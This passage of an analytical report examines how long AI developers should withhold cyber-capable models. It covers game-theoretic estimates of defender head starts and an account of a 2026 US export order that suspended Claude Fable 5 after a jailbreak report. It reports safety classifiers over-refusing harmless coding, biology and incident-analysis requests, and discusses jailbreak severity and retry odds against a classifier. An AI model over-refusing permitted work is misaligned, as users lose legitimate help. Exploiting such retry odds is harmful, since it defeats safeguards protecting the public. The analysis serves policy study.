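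Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete. But with GPT-4o, in the first row of the table, the defender finishes first despite the extra steps because exploits are so hard to build. The attacker's lead in the later rows also depends on the panel's estimate that AI has improved faster at building exploits than at writing patches.

### How the cost of delay changes the best window

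For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window is 24 weeks. They set the cost of delay at 0.05 units a week, so 20 weeks of waiting count the same as one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. Compared with immediate release, the 24-week window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and costs the developer 1.20, a net gain of 2.28.

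Keeping the model from attackers for the full 48 weeks would double the cost of delay to 2.40. The defender's welfare is −9.47 when the gap never closes, which suggests that the longer delay would improve it by only about another 0.27 units. Most of the benefit comes early, because by week 24 the defender has usually shipped the patches and many users have installed them.

A higher cost of delay shortens the best window, and a larger improvement in the new model lengthens it. The cost is the weakest part of the calculation because Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it. They tried values from 0 to 0.5 and chose 0.05 from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. The best window of 24 weeks therefore depends partly on the cost they chose.

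The number of flaws matters just as much. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls from 24 weeks to 12. The number of possible situations grows so quickly with each added flaw that the researchers could not calculate the game for more than three, far fewer than the 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox.

Their finding that some head start is better than none is more reliable. For a single flaw, they varied the estimated success rates at random 150 times for each of four model upgrades, and a head start for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of cases. They also found that the defender's success at writing and testing patches affected the damage most. This supports paying for more reviewers and maintainers during a delay, as well as giving them a better model.

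### How reliable the estimated success rates are

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the method behind these estimates by asking panels of language models to predict AI systems' scores on three security tests. The two leading models' predictions were off by about five percentage points on average. But the panellists were overconfident, and the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. On one test, their largest error was for a system better than all the examples they had seen. Panellists may have made the same kind of error with Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of earlier models at building exploits.

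No existing data show how often an organisation using a given model finishes a patch in a week, so researchers cannot check a prediction of that rate as they could a prediction about a test score. The random variations do not solve this problem, because they reflect only how much five copies of GPT-5.1 disagreed and do not account for any mistake that all five made.

Direct tests cast doubt on the panel's estimate that writing a patch is easier than building an exploit for every model. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two of the researchers behind the game, gave seven AI systems attack and repair tasks in five software environments with no published solutions. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores were higher in three. On 209 published flaws, GPT-5.5 completed 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude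 Opus 4.7 completed 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better at repairs than attacks.

These scores are not weekly success rates, and the attack and repair tasks had different pass marks. But the game is sensitive to errors in the panel's estimates. If Mythos Preview were half as likely to write a patch each week as the panel estimated, the defender would need 13.4 weeks to ship one. An attacker with Opus 4.6 would be ready in 11.7 weeks, so the better model would no longer put the defender ahead on average.

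The game also assumes that a patch works for everyone who installs it. Heldt and colleagues found that after a defender had stopped the first attack, a different one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests.

The estimate of how fast users install patches is probably also too optimistic. Landolt and colleagues assumed that a patch reaches every user in 63 days, which is a software industry average for the time to fix a flaw. If users install a patch at a steady pace and take 63 days on average, the last users install it after 126 days. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that patches for some business software take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

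Two other simplifications affect the estimated damage. The attacker in the game wants to cause as much harm as possible and pays nothing to attack, whereas real criminals ignore most flaws because exploiting them would be unprofitable. This exaggerates the harm, and Landolt and colleagues describe their result as an upper limit. The defender, however, can see the attacker's exact progress, which no real defender can.

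The most serious omission for a developer choosing a window is the possibility that attackers can get a similar model from another company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview in some tests, went on sale within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. A 24-week window is worth much less if attackers have a good substitute by week three.

### Who is delayed

Commey's calculation centres on how quickly people find substitutes for a model while its developer withholds it. Well-resourced attackers find something equally useful at a yearly rate S, and ordinary defenders do so at a yearly rate D. The default values, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 for S and 0.70 for D. They correspond to average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

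The total rate is the sum of the rates for the separate routes. For example, an attacker might find a substitute through a competitor's release at a rate of 0.5 a year, through distillation at 0.35 and through theft at 0.1, for a total of 0.95 a year.

The chance that an attacker still has no substitute after t years is exp(−S·t). Releasing the model helps only people without a substitute, so if the model gives its user an ability worth q, releasing it adds q·exp(−S·t) to an attacker's expected ability at time t and q·exp(−D·t) to a defender's.

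| Time since release | Well-resourced attackers | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79q | 0.84q | nearly q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | nearly q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | nearly q |

After a year, defenders have gained more from release than well-resourced attackers have, because more of the defenders would otherwise still be waiting for a substitute. Opportunists gain the most, since they would rarely have found one on their own. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how many opportunists there are, how much damage they do and how well defenders use the model.

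Attackers gain more from release than defenders do if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82q to an attacker's expected ability after a year and 0.22q to a defender's. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. At the default rates, attackers gain more after a year if the model is at least 29% more useful to them than to defenders.

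### When release is better than control

Commey compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Skilled users can remove the safeguards from published weights, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.

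In a simplified comparison, publishing the weights is better than permanent control if well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than a threshold rate:

threshold rate = r × k / (1 − k)

Here r is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later harm and is 0.35 a year by default. The numerator of the ratio k is how much worse release would be than control if these attackers could never find a substitute. The denominator is all the harm they would do over time if they had the model from the start.

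If k is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.53 a year, so release is better when attackers would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. If k is 0.8, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, and release is better only when the average wait is less than nine months. At the default rate of 0.95, release is better when k is below about 0.73. Whether other attackers would find substitutes quickly or never, control is better if opportunists would do so much damage that k reaches 1, and release is better if k is zero or less.

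No simple formula compares all four policies, so Commey compared them by computer. With the default values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, but it scored only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards (−1.067 against −1.112). Commey warns against treating this result as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year maximum allowed for the window.

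Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of values and 32.3% with a wider range.

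The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunists did little harm and in 38.2% when they did a lot. How quickly well-resourced attackers found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range to 12.9% in the fastest. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know about unskilled attackers at least as much as about foreign intelligence services.

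None of the four policies matches what Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Commey's defender-first window ends when the developer publishes the model's weights, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 only through hosted access. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, which makes ending the window too early less dangerous.

### The chance of a head start

Giving defenders early access achieves little unless they finish protecting their systems before attackers get the model or a substitute. If defenders finish at a yearly rate m and the window lasts w years, the chance of this is:

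chance of a head start = m / (m + S) × (1 − exp(−(m + S) × w))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish first if time were unlimited. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey sets m to 2.5 by default and tests values from 1 to 4 in the main comparison. The table illustrates fast defenders with an m of 4, which means they need three months on average, and slow defenders with an m of 1, which means they need a year.

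| Defenders' rate (m) | Attackers' rate (S) | 30 days | 3 months | 1 year | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 27% | 57% | 80% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 8% | 20% | 44% | 51% |
| 4 | 4 | 24% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

In a short window, the defenders' speed matters much more than the attackers'. Attackers who find substitutes four times as fast reduce the chance of a 30-day head start only from 27% to 24%, while slow defenders reduce it to 8%. In a longer window, substitutes become a serious limit. If attackers are as fast as defenders, even an unlimited window gives only a 50% chance.

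With fast defenders and the default rate for attackers, a nine-week window like Anthropic's gives a typical defender a 46% chance of finishing in time. If 1,000 organisations took part, about 460 would on average finish in time, and an attacker could choose among the other 540.

### When a delay is too long

Each extra day of delay adds less protection than the one before, but the downsides of waiting don't shrink in the same way. With fast defenders and the default rate for attackers, the first day adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a head start. After three months, another day adds 0.3 points, and after a year it adds less than 0.01.

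A simplified version of the calculation shows when another day starts to cost more than it is worth. If a head start is worth V dollars and each year of delay costs c dollars, the best window in years is:

best window = ln(m × V / c) / (m + S)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Holding back Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic about $12.7 million a day in sales, or about $4.6 billion a year, assuming that the model would have raised revenue by 10%. The table uses this cost and assumes fast defenders.

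| Value of a head start | Attackers' rate (S) | Best window |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion or less | any | None |
| $4.6 billion | 0.95 | 102 days |
| $4.6 billion | 4 | 63 days |
| $46 billion | 0.95 | 272 days |

A tenfold increase in the value of a head start adds only about 170 days to the best window, so a rough estimate of that value can still be useful. Faster substitutes shorten the window. Commey proves that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting, the window shrinks towards zero as attackers become faster.

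The dollar figures are only an illustration, because a developer's lost sales are not the same as the cost of a delay to society.

### What both models leave out

Both models assume constant rates. In Commey's model, an attacker is as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the fiftieth. But the release of one powerful open-weight model can give everyone a substitute on the same day. Waiting beyond that day adds nothing to the head start, although the formula would still show a gain.

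Constant weekly chances also fit the evidence on exploits poorly. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), an article on EU cybersecurity law, uses a public dataset of 3,549 flaws and their exploits. Exploits for recent flaws tend to cluster around the time of publication. The median time from publication to the first exploit fell from 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. That comparison exaggerates the change, because a flaw published in 2026 cannot yet have taken 771 days to exploit. In a larger set of public records, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from publication to attack.

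Neither model accounts for defenders speeding up as a deadline approaches, the main effect Arora and colleagues studied. If defenders do respond to deadlines, a developer that announces a firm release date may get more patches than one that leaves the date open, and the best window is shorter than either model suggests.

The calculations also don't count cloud providers' revenue separately. Commey notes that a cloud provider can profit whether a developer restricts its model or publishes the weights, but does not estimate how much. For a single delay the omission hardly matters, because the fees that cloud providers lose are less than a tenth of the developer's lost sales, and raising the cost of delay by 10% would shorten the 102-day window by only a week. Neither model can show how repeated delays would affect investment, because each covers only one release.

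A developer's own interests can make the window too short or too long. Landolt and colleagues warn that a developer may release a model too early because the developer itself bears the cost of waiting. Commey points out that it may also restrict a model for too long, because controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer.

### Which inputs a regulator could measure

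*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public records to compare 13 US organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic does not serve. The US group disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, and it fixed reported flaws just as quickly. Lbath and colleagues likewise found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. Early access seems to have helped defenders find more flaws but not fix each one faster, whereas Landolt and colleagues assumed that a better model speeds up both.

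Mosk also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the US group's flaws within a month of disclosure. The share fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the organisations disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. The result therefore doesn't show that early access prevented attacks, but it does suggest that the extra disclosures didn't cause more attacks.

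Some of the protection spread to companies without early access, a benefit that neither model includes. Independent researchers who had previously searched only the US group's software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

A regulator with the power to request confidential records could measure more than Mosk could, although every input would still have gaps.

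| Input | Possible evidence | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write and ship a patch | Disclosure records, reports from early users | Flaws that defenders never report |
| Time for users to install it | Software makers' update logs | Devices that send no data |
| Defenders covered | The developer's list of approved users | How well they used the model |
| Cost of delay | Sales, contracts and computing bills | Sales the new model would have made |
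| Attackers' time to a substitute | Regular tests of competing models | Secret theft and distillation |
| Harm from opportunists | Blocked requests, closed accounts | What they would do without safeguards |

The regulator should also measure how often safeguards block legitimate security work. Commey describes a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

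The first four inputs in the table are the easiest to measure, and they mostly concern how fast defenders work and what is lost by waiting. Commey recommends ending a defender-first window when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as testing their patches and covering important open-source software, rather than only after a set time. New foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, or a failure to install the promised patches would each trigger a new review.

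## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In both of these models, the developer decides how long people wait. But on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting both down worldwide. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, while some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks.

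### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within two days. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

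The next day, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick's letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay on sale.

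| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Anyone | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 to 30 | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| From July 1 | Anyone | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

### How Commerce used export law

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in its guide *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in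 countries such as China and Russia.

The order could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in Texas gives controlled technology to a French colleague in the same office, US law treats this as an export to France. By the same reasoning, letting a Canadian in San Francisco use Fable 5 would be an export to Canada.

Mayer Brown considers this use of the law unprecedented. Commerce had tried to control model weights in its 2025 framework, but had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns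 particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how Commerce might defend the order. Customers who send Fable 5 a question get an answer but never see the weights, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of the model through distillation. But its rules on deemed exports exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the finished program. So the possibility of copying alone has not been enough to make something a deemed export.

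Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted it a week later.

Critics also objected to how Commerce made the decision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Skipping that review let Commerce act a day after Jassy's call, but it also meant that nobody outside the department had to agree that the danger justified the shutdown.

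### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, focused instead on the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Reece (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote, "The Admin did this reluctantly."

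Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had produced nothing people could not get from other models. When it later tested this claim, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the software flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

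Anthropic had an interest in this result, but at least one outside expert agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing unusual, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker could not have used the same jailbreak to get something worse. On the second point, Anthropic relied on the design of its safeguards, which deliberately block many harmless requests so that a small breach does not reach the dangerous ones. It believed the jailbreak had unlocked only tasks in this safety margin. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak,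 meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. An administration official told Axios that talks lasted hours on the morning of June 12, while the company's source described a sudden deadline with no details of the threat. Either way, Anthropic could not have fixed the jailbreak in 90 minutes. The new safeguard that satisfied the government took about two weeks to develop, so switching the models off was the only way to comply in time.

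Some officials had wanted controls for other reasons. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to receive Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

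Relations were already poor because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this influenced the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). But the jailbreak was probably not the government's only concern, since the settlement covered much more than fixing it.

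Amazon's motives also attracted suspicion, because it sells models that compete with Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thinks Amazon will often see Anthropic as "the enemy". But Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic, so it had a strong reason to want Anthropic to do well. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Kessler later denied that the order had resulted from a phone call and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks.

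### What defenders lost

On June 14, security executives and researchers published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they were not uniquely good at it. Many signatories used other models, including open ones, for the same work every day. They argued that a model cannot help programmers write secure code unless it can recognise insecure code, so the government should not treat that ability as a weapon. They also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous.

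SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports two criticisms of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, pointed out that some signatories had previously described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, cofounder of a security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself, because if other models could do the same work, defenders had lost little when the government took these two away. He also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

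Korman's objection is strong for the 18 days themselves. Fable 5's safeguards already sent many security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout. A defender who asked Fable 5 to look for flaws on June 11 might therefore have received an answer from Opus 4.8, and could have got the same answer by asking Opus 4.8 directly on June 13.

The Glasswing partners who had Mythos 5 lost more, but they had used it for only three days. Lutnick's order did not name the older Mythos Preview, so they may still have had access to it. Open-source maintainers already knew of far more flaws than they could fix, so a two-week pause in finding new ones probably made little difference to them. The pause could have done more harm to companies that repair their own software quickly, as Mozilla does.

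Stamos was more worried about the precedent. He told Axios that the government had in effect ruled out American models for defensive security research. If developers expect a shutdown whenever a model proves good at finding flaws, they have a reason to make their models worse at it, which would hamper defenders long after Fable 5 returned.

### The settlement

Technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington the weekend after the order. The first talks reached an impasse, but on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. His letter also let foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners use the model, according to Mayer Brown. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Amodei reduced friction by staying out of the later negotiations, while another co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick.

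The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

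Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of promises. The company said it would give government testers early access to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years.

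The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to write a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores each jailbreak on four questions.

| Question | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| How much ability does it add? | Existing tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | One narrow task | Many different tasks |
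| How much work does an attack still take? | Skilled effort and many attempts | One or two attempts |
| How easily can others get it? | It takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question, going by Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale could have shortened the argument in June by giving officials a specific claim to check before they ordered a shutdown. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge, so a regulator would need to test their scores independently.

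### Why the direct loss was small

Few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic's older models were available as replacements. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, and Opus models cost $25. A customer who moved the same work to Opus 4.8 therefore still paid Anthropic about half as much as before, and the company no longer had to pay to run its larger model.

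If Fable 5 would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10%, the suspension cost the company about $229 million, or 2% of second-quarter revenue, based on that quarter's average daily sales. The cloud providers would have lost about $18 million in marketplace fees. Their customers waited slightly longer than Anthropic's direct customers, because on July 1 Anthropic restored access only on its own platforms.

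Anthropic would not have earned part of that $229 million anyway, because it had included Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for the first two weeks, after which subscribers would pay extra to use it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that developers often subsidise their most powerful models at first, so the order cut short an expensive promotion. The saving was temporary, because Anthropic repeated the offer when Fable 5 returned and eventually extended it to July 12, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. Subscribers still got about two weeks in total.

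Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses that used Fable 5 in their own software to find every program that could call Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and redirect it. Some programs switch automatically to a developer's latest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. Companies also had to check that their contracts and industry rules allowed a replacement model before switching to it. Nobody has published an estimate of what this work cost businesses.

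### Why analysts feared a larger loss

Analysts worried much more about how customers and investors would react if they expected further shutdowns. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a research note that Axios quotes. A business can protect itself by making its software work with models from two developers. Building and testing this costs money, and each developer then gets a smaller and less certain share of the business's spending.

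The same fear could affect OpenAI and Google, because customers now knew that the government might act against any leading model. Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute, expected open models to benefit. He told Axios that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers. The article gave the example of China's restrictions on rare earths, after which other countries began looking to mine their own. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the US power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

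*What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, a note from the Swiss bank UBS, describes how lasting restrictions could weaken investment. If a more capable model is more likely to attract a government order, developers have less reason to pay for training it. UBS estimated that training accounts for about half of the demand for AI computing. On that estimate, cutting training by a fifth would reduce total demand by a tenth, and cloud providers would lose far more than the fees they lost during the suspension. UBS presented this as a bad case and thought the effect on the industry would be marginal unless the restrictions spread or lasted longer than investors expected.

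UBS also reported that British and Canadian researchers in the United States could no longer work on frontier models. The rules define foreign nationals by legal status, so they do not cover foreign-born researchers who have become citizens or permanent residents. A permanent ban would give the researchers it covers a good reason to join a laboratory in another country. But Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5, and a few days longer for Fable 5. An interruption that short is unlikely to make many people emigrate, though it might influence someone choosing between job offers.

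Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. He also predicted that Anthropic and the government would settle within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later, but the settlement took much longer.

Anthropic's later results show little sign of these larger losses. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, and in the autumn it promised to buy more computing from Google. But the company might have grown faster without the order, and customers who added a second supplier would not appear in its accounts as a loss.

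### Forecasts and the actual share sale

*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tries to separate the effect of the order from everything else affecting Anthropic. It compares forecasts the company made before the order with those it made on June 18, during the suspension. FutureSearch reran some of the forecasts on July 1. The median forecast is the middle of the range of outcomes, and FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that Anthropic's value would fall below the low end of that range.

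| Forecast | Before the order | June 18 | July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not rerun |
| Chance of a stock market listing by May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% | Not given |
| Date of the listing, median | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
| Value 90 days after the listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
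| Value 90 days after the listing, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

FutureSearch kept the same forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue (what the company would earn in a year at its current rate) because it thought the order had hardly affected Anthropic's main business. Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing coding product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which stayed on sale.

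The order mainly made bad outcomes more likely for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic would have to explain the order to investors in its prospectus, and one more round of questions from the stock market regulator could have pushed the listing into 2027. FutureSearch moved the late end of its range for the listing date from May 2027 to April 2028. After Commerce lifted the order, FutureSearch estimated that between half and three quarters of the damage had disappeared. Its low-end valuation recovered $93 billion of the $123 billion it had lost.

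The order may not explain all of that $123 billion. FutureSearch also raised the high end of its valuation range, from $1.60 trillion to $1.84 trillion, after SpaceX went public at a high price. Because the range widened in both directions, some of the fall at the low end may reflect greater uncertainty about what investors would pay for companies of this kind.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), about four weeks before the median date in the June 18 forecast. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Anthropic had expected $70 to $78 a share, and the offering grew from 825 million to 980 million shares.

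The price was 38% above FutureSearch's median from June and more than twice its low end, though the forecast concerns the value in February 2027. The delay to the listing that FutureSearch thought possible did not happen. The order may still have cost investors money, because nobody knows what they would have paid without it. The successful listing also does not show whether 88% or 78% was the better estimate, since a listing was likely under both.

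Anthropic still warned investors in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the public version of October 26, the company warned that its views on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Investors paid more than Anthropic had expected despite these warnings. Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely another order is.

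### What the new safeguard achieved

The clearest technical result of the suspension was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers it misses may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

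The 99% figure applies only to that one technique, not to jailbreaks in general. It is also a per-attempt rate, and attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic watches for patterns of misuse and can close accounts, so the true chance is probably lower.

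Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the case for the shutdown, because the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 already had.

The extra protection inconvenienced legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and promised to reduce these errors over the following weeks. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

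Anthropic has not published the classifier's error rate, but even a low one can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it would stop about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one it caught. Each affected user would lose only the difference between Fable 5's answer and Opus 4.8's, but that difference is why a programmer pays twice as much for Fable 5. The refusals continued after July 1, so over a year they could harm customers more than the 18 days offline did.

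### How much security the suspension bought

Shutting the models down worldwide kept them from attackers more completely than the order required. If Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, a foreign intelligence service could have used an American's account. Taking both models offline prevented this and also stopped anyone from distilling them.

But the protection lasted at most 18 days, and other models could already do what alarmed the government. An attacker who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could have bought access to GPT-5.5 on June 13 or run an open-weight Chinese model. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that week he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a computer with ransomware. The order hindered only attackers who could have got something more dangerous out of Fable 5, and no tester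 had publicly shown that this was possible.

The suspension also gave defenders no head start. In the game Landolt and colleagues studied, waiting helps because defenders have the new model while attackers do not. For the first two weeks of the suspension, neither side had Mythos 5. Anthropic used the time to improve the safeguards. It could have done that while still selling Fable 5, though someone might have exploited the jailbreak in the meantime.

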